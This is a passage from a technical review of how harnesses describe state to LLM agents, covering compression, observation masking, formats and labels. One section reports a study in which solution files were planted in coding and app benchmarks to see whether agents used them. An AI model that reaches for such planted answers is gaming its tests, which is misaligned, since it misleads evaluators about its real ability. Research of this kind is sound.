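While the agent is searching, the description lists the places it has already checked. Once the agent picks up the target, the program deletes that list. This is harmless as long as the agent has the right object and doesn't lose it, but if it had to search again, it would have no record of where it had looked.

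The program also works out which stage of the task the agent has reached, information the raw history lacks. When Chittepu and colleagues hid these progress fields from the agent, success fell by 36.1 points, more than when they hid any other kind of field. Hiding the agent's current location lowered it by only 5.2 points. In Clean & Place, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out.

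A designer might not have guessed this from the agent's written reasoning. In ALFWorld, only 2.4% of the agent's references to its description were to progress fields. However, the search had built each description around all of its fields, so an agent with a different description might manage without a progress field.

### Changing the agent or the task

A description that suits one agent may omit something that another needs. Chittepu and colleagues tested this by giving the ALFWorld programs, unchanged, to Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower than with its full history (interval for the change −5.9 to +2.5). The largest drop, from 95% to 84% in Look in Light, was a difference of only two tasks out of 19. BLINDER's lists also transferred fairly well. GPT-3.5 did better with them than with the full list or the summary in three of five tasks, even though BLINDER had learned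 from a much smaller model.

These results are encouraging, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that transfer is not guaranteed, because a weaker agent may need to be told things that a stronger one can infer. They recommend repeating the search for each new model.

Changing the task is riskier because each program in the study serves one family of tasks. The Pick & Place program, for example, doesn't track whether an object is clean. An agent with that program that had to wash a cup before putting it away would face the same problem that reduced success to 4% in Clean & Place. The harness would need to identify the kind of task and choose the right program, or use the full history when none fits.

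### What an average can hide

A description can preserve average success and still make some tasks harder. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such tasks to improve the written guidelines that an LLM follows when it shortens an agent's history. The method runs the agent on practice tasks with and without compression, and collects those where the agent succeeds with the full history but fails with the shortened one. Another model compares the two histories, describes what went missing and rewrites the guidelines. A second round uses successful runs to identify and remove material that the agent did not use.

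Kang and colleagues tested ACON with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. ACON shortened the longest prompt in a task by about a quarter on average, and overall success barely changed.

| History the agent received | All 168 tasks | 57 easy | 48 medium | 63 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.0% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% |
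| ACON, both rounds | 56.5% | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| Summary with general instructions | 43.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% |
| Most recent steps only | 45.8% | 84.2% | 39.6% | 15.9% |

With ACON, the agent solved three more easy tasks, four more medium tasks and six fewer hard ones. The drop on hard tasks could be chance, but the agent also did worse on them with each of the other nine compression methods compared. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the effect for a company that uses its agent mainly for hard tasks.

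Rare losses are even harder to detect. Chittepu and colleagues tested each ALFWorld program on 12 practice tasks during the search. If a program discards a fact that matters in one task out of a hundred, the chance that none of the 12 tasks reveals the problem is 0.99¹², or about 89%. Even if the fact occasionally mattered in those tasks, the search would still accept the program, because it allows a 10% loss of success. Where a rare mistake would have serious consequences, a designer needs to test those cases separately or require the program to keep certain facts.

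### Is it enough to hide old observations?

An elaborate search is worthwhile only if it beats simple methods. One of the simplest is observation masking, in which the harness replaces old observations with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with LLM-written summaries in SWE-agent, a harness for agents that fix software bugs. Observations such as files and test results made up about 84% of the text in a typical step, so masking old ones greatly shortens the context.

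Masking left the latest ten observations visible. The summary method also kept the latest ten steps in full and periodically condensed the older ones. The table shows how many of the 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark each agent solved, with the average cost per problem in brackets. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
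|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

In four of the five rows, masking and summaries scored within about a point of each other. In the last row, masking scored five points higher, although agents solved significantly fewer problems with either one than with the full history. Summaries also led some agents to work for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have made the agent stop.

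Combining the two methods, by masking old observations and summarizing only after a long delay, cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone on 50 of the problems.

Masking suits coding agents because they can usually retrieve the hidden information, for example by reopening a file. The LLM in King of the Hill cannot look up where an enemy was before it stepped behind a wall. However, retrieving information takes extra commands. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), three versions of masking led Qwen3.6-27B to run 2.6 to 5.3 more commands per task, mostly to read files and search, with no increase in edits.

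A more careful harness could hide only observations that are certainly out of date, such as the contents of a file that the agent has since edited. The same experiments tested this rule, but it saved little because those observations made up just 12% of the observation text. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) points out that a later edit may need a name or a piece of code from the remaining observations that did not seem important when the agent first saw it. One harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) deals with this by storing hidden observations outside the prompt and letting the model retrieve them.

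### Even masking needs testing

The success of masking is a reason to avoid complicated methods, but a designer still has to choose how much to hide. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved from SWE-agent to another harness, OpenHands, keeping ten observations made performance much worse. Masking matched summaries again only after they raised the number to 58. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent deletes some of them, so the same number of steps contains less useful information in OpenHands.

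Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, found similar variation among agents that answer questions by searching documents. They changed the model and the search engine, but always kept the latest five observations and used the same harness and prompts.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% |
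| Qwen3.6-35B, BrowseComp-Plus | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(The BrowseComp-Plus rows all use the same search engine.)

The first two models have the same size and design, yet masking helped one about three times as much as the other. For GPT-OSS-120B, masking raised accuracy on one benchmark, made no difference on another and lowered accuracy on a third. Zhang and colleagues explain that masking frees space for more searches, which helps an agent that has trouble separating evidence from irrelevant text. Masking hurts accuracy when it hides evidence the agent would have used.

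### Letting a model design the description

Running all these tests takes time, so a designer might prefer to have an LLM invent a good description from its knowledge of the task. *Abstraction Agent*, published in September 2026, does this for card games. The LLM only designs the description, which a program then uses to solve the game.

The LLM reads the rules and proposes several features of a hand, such as how likely it is to improve. For each feature, it describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean and scores every possible hand. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups hands with similar scores. The LLM receives no feedback from the solver along the way.

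The experiments compared these groups with a standard method that sorts poker hands by their average chance of winning. The table shows how exploitable the resulting strategy was relative to the standard method's in two Texas hold'em situations, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Number of groups | GPT-5.5's groups relative to the standard method |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.38 |

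With 100 groups, exploitability fell by about 62%. The same procedure beat a simple ranking in a newly invented game about racing rovers, so GPT-5.5 was not just repeating memorized poker advice. But two smaller models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, did worse than the standard poker method with both 50 and 100 groups. A more specialized method, which also calculates how a hand's strength may change with the next card, beat GPT-5.5's groups in the comparison with 50 groups.

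*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) presents another way to group actions without expert knowledge of the game. It treats each action in a record of play as a word and uses a language-processing method to find actions that occur in similar contexts. This method too produced useful groups but did not beat algorithms designed for a specific game.

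A designer limited to 20 groups would have done better with the standard method than with GPT-5.5's. The features looked sensible in either case, and the researchers found the weakness only when they solved the game and measured the result.

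## Whether agents lack information or fail to use it

An agent may make a bad decision because the description left out a fact it needed, or because it failed to use a fact that was in the prompt. In King of the Hill, the model cannot work out where a hidden enemy was, because the prompt doesn't record it. But if the model orders a retreat for an agent whose health reads HIGH (100 %), missing health information can't explain the mistake.

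A designer who thinks the agent lacks a fact will add text to the description, while one who thinks the agent overlooks facts will usually cut some. Much of the dispute over whether to give agents raw state or summaries is about which problem is more common. Final scores can't settle this because both problems produce the same failure, so researchers have had to change the description one piece at a time and compare the results.

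### Full records and short summaries

In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) kept eight open-weight models fixed and varied the length, structure and spatial form of the state description. To test length, they gave the agent either a record of its past steps or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every step. Both prompts also included the current observation.

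They used three kinds of task. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, it collects a message and carries it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. BabyAI is the navigation game that Chittepu and colleagues also used for their learned programs. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent completed the task.

| Task and model | Full history | Summary |
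|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Tower of Hanoi, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Tower of Hanoi, Llama3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Tower of Hanoi, LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Messenger, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Messenger, Llama3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| BabyAI, go to an object, LLaVA-7B | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| BabyAI, open a door, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In Tower of Hanoi, the best next move depends only on where the disks are now, which the current observation already shows. Replacing the history with a summary therefore removed nothing the agent needed. The models that improved had already been given the disk positions but had failed to use them, apparently because the record of old moves interfered.

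The past matters more in the other tasks. The sample Messenger prompt lists how far away each object is but not in which direction, so an agent has to compare distances before and after a move to tell whether it is getting closer. Some summaries dropped those distances. Llama3.1-8B, for example, only listed the names of "entities nearby". In BabyAI, weaker models' summaries sometimes reported progress that hadn't happened, such as picking up an object, and the agent would then stop early as if it had finished.

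Not every failure in Messenger came from the summary, however. Some agents chose to do nothing when the message was one step away.

A few of the most striking differences are the least certain. Llama3.3-70B played Tower of Hanoi only five times under each condition, and its full-history scores varied so much that the rise to 1.00 was not statistically significant. The BabyAI drop from 0.80 to 0.40 is a fall from eight successes out of ten to four, which could also be chance. The Tower of Hanoi gains for DeepSeek and Qwen3-VL are better supported, with ten runs each and a significant difference.

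### Replacing the summary with a correct one

A model that writes its own summary can fail because it writes a bad summary or because it can't act on a good one. Wong and colleagues separated these causes in Tower of Hanoi by having a program use the simulator to write a summary that stated the true position of the disks and the goal.

| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Correct summary |
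|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Replacing the history with DeepSeek's own summary raised its score by 0.14, and correcting the summary raised it by another 0.08. Wong and colleagues attribute the second gain to omissions and distortions in the model's summaries. But DeepSeek still fell 0.43 short of a perfect score when it had a correct, short statement of everything the next move depends on. Missing information can't explain that shortfall, which is about twice the size of the two gains combined.

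LLaVA-Phi3 did worse with each change and never scored when given the correct summary. It evidently could not use an accurate description of the pegs to choose a useful move, so further improving the summary for this model would be wasted effort.

The order of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Each score is an average of only five runs, and the significance tests compared each kind of summary with the full history but didn't compare the two kinds with each other. Scores also shifted between experiments. DeepSeek with its own summary scored 0.70 in the first comparison and 0.49 in this one, and Qwen3-VL-32B with a summary scored 0.98 in one experiment and 0.65 in another. Both shifts are much larger than the 0.08 gain from a correct summary.

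### The same facts in another format

Wong and colleagues also changed the format of the Tower of Hanoi position while keeping every fact. With all the disks on the first peg, the agent might read a sentence such as "Peg A has disk 2 at the bottom", a dictionary or a matrix:

```
Dictionary:  'A': [2, 1, 0], 'B': [], 'C': []
Matrix:      [[2, 1, 0], [-1, -1, -1], [-1, -1, -1]]
```

There was also a tagged list, which resembles the dictionary but marks the top and bottom of each peg in words.

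| Model | Sentences | Tagged list | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A short program could convert any of these formats into any other, so an ideal agent would play equally well with all four. But Llama3.3-70B lost more than half its score when given a dictionary instead of sentences. LLaVA-7B kept trying to move disks from pegs that the dictionary showed as empty, and some models treated the −1 in the matrix, which only fills an unused space, as a real disk.

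DeepSeek did better with the dictionary than with sentences, although the difference was not significant. Successful agents used the empty brackets to rule out illegal moves before planning. Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained on more code handle such formats better, but they did not measure how much code each model was trained on.

Results in Messenger were less clear because some of its formats also changed which facts the agent received. Adding the agent's own coordinates to the sentences raised DeepSeek's score from 0.58 to 0.75 and lowered LLaVA-Phi3's from 0.43 to 0.23. A grid of letters generally lowered scores, partly because models failed to keep track of which letter stood for the enemy, the message or the goal.

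### Maps that the model draws itself

In another test, the model was prompted to draw a small map in text characters before each action, a technique called Visualization-of-Thought. The map gives the model no new facts, so if it helps, the model must have been failing to use the facts it already had.

In the BabyAI task of picking up an object, Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded in 24% of 25 runs without a map and 68% when it constructed one. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from one success in ten to ten in ten. But when Wong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5VL-7B a correct map drawn by a program, it succeeded only 16% of the time, so it benefited from a map only when it constructed the map itself.

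Wong and colleagues think drawing a map forces the model to work out step by step where things are. They also mention that the program's layout may have been unfamiliar to the model. The map prompt also called for notes and a short chain of reasoning, while the ordinary prompt called only for a concise reason, so the extra writing may have helped regardless of its content. Asking for the same amount of reasoning without a map would test this.

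Drawing maps did not always help. In the simpler task of walking to an object, Qwen2.5VL-7B fell from 96% to 60% when it had to draw one. Smaller models often drew wrong or inconsistent maps, which added false facts to a correct prompt.

### A puzzle that became easier with false feedback

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent must discover these dependencies by trial and error, and it fails if it doesn't move the target part within 20 steps.

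In different trials, o1 received photographs, photographs with depth measurements, or text giving the exact position of every part. It solved eight of ten puzzles with each type of input. It solved all eight within 11 steps with photographs, but needed up to 15 with text. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time using the same text, and reached 80% within nine steps. So the text contained enough information to solve the puzzles in fewer steps than o1 took with any input.

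When it saw photographs, o1 misjudged the result of about 22% of its actions, compared with about 5% when it read the exact positions. It made the errors in the second case even though the prompt contained the correct answer.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes themselves were helping. To test this, they built a text-only simulation in which the harness sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. In 30 trials at each noise level, GPT-4o solved 7 puzzles (23.3%) when every report was true and roughly 20 (about 2.85 times as many) when 40% of the reports were false. Its success rate fell at higher noise levels.

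Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal agent could not gain from having true reports replaced with less reliable ones. GPT-4o did gain, probably because true feedback kept it repeating the same actions. When a part doesn't move, the true description of the state doesn't change, and an agent that reads the same description again tends to repeat itself. With true feedback, the agent repeated a sequence of at least three actions in about 80% of trials. At 40% noise, that share was about a quarter lower.

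However, the link between loops and failure is only a correlation. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials are shorter and leave less room for repetition. A better test would keep every report true and add a warning when the agent is about to repeat itself. If this raised the success rate as much as the false reports did, it would support the explanation and give designers a safer remedy.

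The difference between photographs and text is much weaker evidence than the simulation. The figures of 11 and 15 steps depend on the slowest successful trial in each set of ten, so one unlucky run could account for the gap. The photographs may also have shown something about the mechanism that the text left out. The simulation result is unlikely to be luck, even though 40% was the best of several noise levels. However, it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that neither model represents the state of the art.

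### Solutions that agents walk past

Loops and long histories make a fact harder to use. Other experiments have put a useful fact in plain view and counted how often agents act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command that the help page listed with the words "returns the complete solution to this task".

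| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the file or command | Attempts in which it opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of attempts but ran the command in 0.5%.

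Agents' written reasoning gives little sign that they avoid a file called "solution" because they suspect a trap or consider it cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that came after each time an agent saw the file. It found no case in which an agent mentioned suspicion, and few in which one preferred its own approach. In SWE-bench Verified, more than 96% of the agents that ignored the solution never mentioned it. Agents may have had reasons they didn't write down, but gpt-oss-120b had no firm objection to running the file, since it did so 95% of the time in Terminal-Bench when the prompt told it to.

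A milder hint also helped. When the agent first saw the file, the harness prompted it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task, and the share of attempts in which it used the solution rose from 37% to 53%. More reasoning helped in Terminal-Bench too. In attempts where it saw the file, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort. Giving agents a special file-editing tool made them less likely to look, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

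In these benchmarks the agent had usually seen only a file name or a line of help text, and still had to run one more command to see the solution itself. Engländer and colleagues also tried pasting the whole solution into the task prompt. This raised gpt-oss-120b's completion rate in Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 76% of attempts, but the agent still failed nearly a quarter of the time.

### One value in two files

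*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task where using the useful fact was clearly not cheating. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The harness either pasted PHREEQC's report into the prompt or saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. An agent could also have PHREEQC write selected values to a second file, which showed more digits than the report.

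One question was about the acidity of a solution after a reaction. The report gave the right answer, 2.751. GPT-5.1 skipped the report, read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun every simulation and find the step at which each agent went wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 on the 137 questions with numerical answers.

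| How GPT-5.2 received the report | Computed the right value | Saw the value, if computed | Chose the right answer, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Saved to a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Saved to a file, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

Multiplying across each row shows that GPT-5.2 answered about 60%, 47% and 59% of questions correctly with the right value in view. Lucky guesses add a little to each figure. Saving the report to a file barely changed what the agent computed. Most of the loss came after the agent had seen the right value, and one extra instruction recovered nearly all of it. An instruction to round correctly did not help.

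To check that the simulations themselves were not responsible, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful run and continued from that point with both kinds of delivery. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the prompt and 61.8% with the report in a file.

When the second file contained the right value, it gave that value more precisely than the report did, but the extra digits led to mistakes. When rounding and cutting off digits gave different answers, GPT-5.2 cut off the digits instead of rounding in 26 of 35 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1 of 35.

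### A correct diagnosis and a bad order

An agent can also notice a fact, state it correctly and still act badly. This is usually called the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), for instance, Gemma 2 27B had to calculate which button in a bandit game was most worth trying. It identified the right button 89% of the time but often pressed a different one.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, measured the gap in a longer task. Each agent ordered stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, came and went. The agent saw only the symptoms and had to write down its reasons for every order, so Deb and Krishnan could check whether it had recognised each problem and how much the problem cost.

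They compared every agent with two programs. The first, whose performance defines a score of 0, ignored the symptoms and always ordered up to a fixed level. The second, whose performance defines a score of 1, used the same observations as the agent to compute probabilities for the hidden problems and chose its orders accordingly.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
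| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models recognised most of the problems, usually in the week they began, yet two of them did worse on average than a program that ignored the symptoms. In one run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, then locked in freight prices for four weeks and ordered far more stock than it could sell. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port but still ordered nothing after two weeks without stock, because it counted 104 units in transit as usable supply even though the congestion was holding them up.

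Missing information may explain some of this. The better program had the exact chance that each problem would start or end in a given week, while the models had only a general description. Without information on how long closures tend to last, a model could easily buy too much protection. But missing information can't explain the differences between models, because they all received the same prompt.

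In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical probes to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. In most cases, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated guesses. Playing the best response to the probes' estimates would have earned more than the models' actual play in about 95% of games.

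Sobotka and colleagues tried printing such estimates in the prompt, but this did not consistently raise payoffs. Even when a fact from the model's internal activity is added to its prompt, the model still has to work out what to do about it.

### Facts the agent never looked up

Most of these experiments made sure the fact was present and then tested whether the agent used it, so the only failures they could find were failures to use it. They don't show that information is rarely missing. In ordinary work, an agent often has to go and get the fact.

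*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks such as issuing a refund, where the agent should check certain records before it acts. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness judged 97.7% of cases correctly when it only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead. It succeeded in 60.3% of cases when it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex were 96.5% and 52.7%. The two kinds of task used different cases, so the drop shows only roughly how much difficulty the investigation added.

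Many agents stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. For these agents, a harness that looked up the required records and put them in the prompt might help more than a better summary of what the agent had already found. Lin and colleagues also found that agents sometimes acted even when the decisive evidence did not exist, which extra records may not prevent.

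Researchers also disagree about when a fact counts as present. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as a failure of use if the agent retrieved at least one relevant memory. But one relevant memory may not be enough to answer the question. If a question depends on both a flight's date and its price, an agent that retrieves only the date lacks information, yet its wrong answer would still count as a failure of use.

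### An experiment that separates the causes

A designer can find out which cause dominates for a particular agent by taking decisions that went wrong and supplying the needed fact in steadily plainer forms. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) did this in *Know It, Act on It* with assistants that should remember users' preferences. They examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using the Mem0 memory system, could state a preference when asked but failed to use it when it mattered. For example, it might correctly state that a user has a pollen allergy but still recommend a picnic in a meadow.

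They first gave the model the passage of conversation that revealed the preference. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, so in those the memory system had probably failed to supply the passage. Another 53.0% succeeded only when the prompt stated the preference plainly, as in "This user has a pollen allergy", so the model had not extracted it from the passage. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not use the preference even when it was stated plainly.

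Information was missing in fewer than a third of these cases, and the most common problem was legibility. The proportions depended heavily on how the user had revealed the preference. A missing passage accounted for 48.7% of failures when the user had stated the preference outright, but only 11.3% when it had come up in passing. The proportions from one task may therefore not hold in another.

The same approach would work for a game or coding agent, with a few additions:

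1. Check for aliasing by comparing what the harness prints, including any history, for states that call for different actions. If two descriptions are identical, the fact is missing, and there is no need to run the model to find out.
2. Save the exact situation before each bad decision and rerun it unchanged. Some bad decisions will disappear by chance, and without this step the designer would credit them to the new description.
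3. Add the needed fact in the harness's usual format. As a control, add an irrelevant fact of the same length, because any change to a prompt can alter a decision.
4. State the needed fact in one plain sentence and remove the material around it.
5. State the fact along with what it implies for the decision, such as "health is 40, and you need more than 50 to win".

If the fact was absent and adding it in the usual format fixes the decision, the agent lacked information. If the fact was already there and the agent improves only when it is shown alone, the agent had trouble picking it out, and a shorter description should help. If the agent improves only when the description also states what the fact implies, it can find the fact but can't reason from it, so the harness should work out the implication. If none of these changes helps, as with LLaVA-Phi3 in Tower of Hanoi, the designer probably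 needs a different model or should take that decision away from the agent.

The experiment needs more runs than most of these studies used. A designer needs about 90 independent runs of each version to reliably distinguish an agent that decides correctly half the time from one that does so 70% of the time. Wong and colleagues used five for the correct summary, and Zenkri and Brock used ten for each kind of input to the robot. Rerunning single decisions from a saved point takes much less computation than repeating whole tasks. The designer should still run the best version to the end, because an agent that makes one better choice may go back to repeating itself a few steps later.

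## Whether a label steers the agent beyond the facts it carries

A label printed beside its number, as in HIGH (100 %), removes no information, but it may still change what a real model decides. It may help the model avoid a mistake in comparing numbers, or reveal the threshold the designer chose. But if the word's ordinary meaning also influences the model, the label steers the agent beyond the facts. For example, "extremely high" sounds like a warning even when it only marks the top of a range.

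### Hard landings with and without labels

An aviation experiment comes close to testing this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, built FlightLLM, which judges from flight data whether an Airbus A320 landed hard and explains why. A landing counts as hard if the vertical acceleration at touchdown reaches 1.5 g. The prompt describes the last 30 seconds of flight with about 40 quantities, such as the time from 20 feet to the ground and how abruptly the pilot moved the pitch control.

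For each quantity, a program compares the flight with others and chooses a label:

| Where the value falls among other flights | Label |
|---|---|
| Up to the 5th percentile | Extremely Low |
| 5th to 25th percentile | Slightly Low |
| 25th to 75th percentile | Normal |
| 75th to 95th percentile | Slightly High |
| 95th percentile and above | Extremely High |

The harness prints the label beside the raw number and an explanation of the quantity. It also gives the model two similar past flights, one with a hard landing and one without, and a prediction from CatBoost, a conventional statistical classifier.

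Xu and colleagues then removed the labeling step and kept the other components. In the table, precision is the share of the model's alarms that were correct, recall is the share of hard landings it flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| | Labels and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85.71% | 67.16% |
| Recall | 64.29% | 80.36% |
| F1 | 73.41% | 73.17% |
| Accuracy | 81.56% | 76.60% |
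| Hard landings caught (derived) | 36 of 56 | 45 of 56 |
| False alarms (derived) | 6 of 85 | 22 of 85 |

The counts in the last two rows are derived from the percentages. They assume a test set of 141 flights, a fifth of the 704 in the study, of which 56 were hard landings. With labels, 36 correct alarms out of 42 give the reported precision, 36 out of 56 give the recall, and 115 correct answers out of 141 give the accuracy. The figures without labels fit in the same way. (The counts imply an F1 of 73.47% with labels, which is the figure in another of the paper's tables.)

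F1 barely changed, but the model raised 42 alarms with labels and 67 without them. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence needed for a yes. Applied to the derived counts, it shows a small gain in ability with labels (an index of 1.84, compared with 1.50 without) that could easily be chance. The rise in the evidence needed for an alarm is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of flights.

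The labels led to nine more missed hard landings and 16 fewer false alarms, so on this test set they are worth having only if a miss is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Hard landings made up 40% of the test set but under 1% of the 37,929 flights in the original records. If the same error rates held across all those flights, the labels would prevent about 7,100 false alarms and lead to about 45 more missed hard landings. Xu and colleagues accept the extra misses because they designed the system to give specialists good explanations, not to sound an alarm.

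### Misses just below a threshold

Xu and colleagues attribute some of the misses to values just below a threshold. A value slightly under the 95th percentile gets the label "Slightly High", and the model may then confidently treat the flight as safe.

Because the prompt included the raw number as well as the label, information lost to a badly placed threshold cannot by itself explain the misses. If Xu and colleagues are right, the model relied on the label and gave too little weight to the number. This remains a plausible guess, because they do not report how many of the missed flights had values near a threshold.

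Numbers without labels can also mislead. Xu and colleagues report that the model tended to treat large unlabeled values as signs of trouble. In their sample flight, the average squared airspeed just before touchdown was in the bottom 5%, even though the figure, 16,011.19, looks very large.

The labels may also have helped because they gave the model each value's rank among other flights, which it had little other way to get. In the sample output, the model describes values as "Top 5%" and "Top 25%", so the prompt probably included these bands as well as the words. A percentile without the words might have reduced false alarms just as much.

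When Xu and colleagues removed the two example flights and kept the labels, the model caught 46 hard landings and raised 27 false alarms (again derived from percentages). Removing the labels had almost the same effect. Anything that shows the model what a normal flight looks like may make it less likely to raise an alarm.

Removing the labeling step may also have removed the explanation printed with each value, although the prompt had a separate dictionary of the quantities. The results come from one small test set and one weak model, apparently an early DeepSeek model, because the ablation figures match the version of FlightLLM that ran on it. The other two versions used GPT-3.5 and GLM-4.7-flash. The task was a single classification, so the results may not hold for an agent that acts over many steps.

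Xu and colleagues also favor labels because, they say, LLMs split long numbers into pieces and lose track of their size. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a similar idea by rounding the numbers in data tables to one, four or eight decimal places, and accuracy stayed the same. The tables did not contain flight data, but the result makes it more likely that FlightLLM's labels helped by supplying a scale than by removing long numbers.

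### Rare is not the same as dangerous

A percentile label means a value is unusual. Every quantity has a top 5%, even in a fleet where every landing is gentle. With about 40 quantities, the average flight in the comparison group gets about four "Extremely" labels, whether or not anything went wrong.

The comparison group also matters. Xu and colleagues describe it only as the "global distribution" of each quantity. If they used all 37,929 flights, about 1,900 would be Extremely High on any given quantity. Only 282 flights had hard landings, so at least 85% of those 1,900 landed normally. If they used the 704-flight sample, the labels would instead understate the danger. If high values of some quantity predicted hard landings perfectly, the dangerous range would cover 40% of the sample, but only 5% of the sample would be labeled Extremely High. Another 20% would be Slightly High, and the remaining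 15% would be Normal.

The wording of a label in a medical prompt can make an unusual value sound dangerous. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the harness marks a measurement CRITICAL if it lies outside the published normal range or more than two standard deviations from the average patient. The normal range for heart rate ends at 100 beats per minute, so a patient with a heart rate of 101 gets a CRITICAL flag. The harness also grades the value more finely, as "elevated" up to 130 and "critically elevated" above that. To a doctor, "critical" usually means that a patient is in immediate danger, and a model trained on medical text has probably learned the same association. Labeling the value UNUSUAL instead would convey the same fact without implying danger.

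### How much can a category change a choice?
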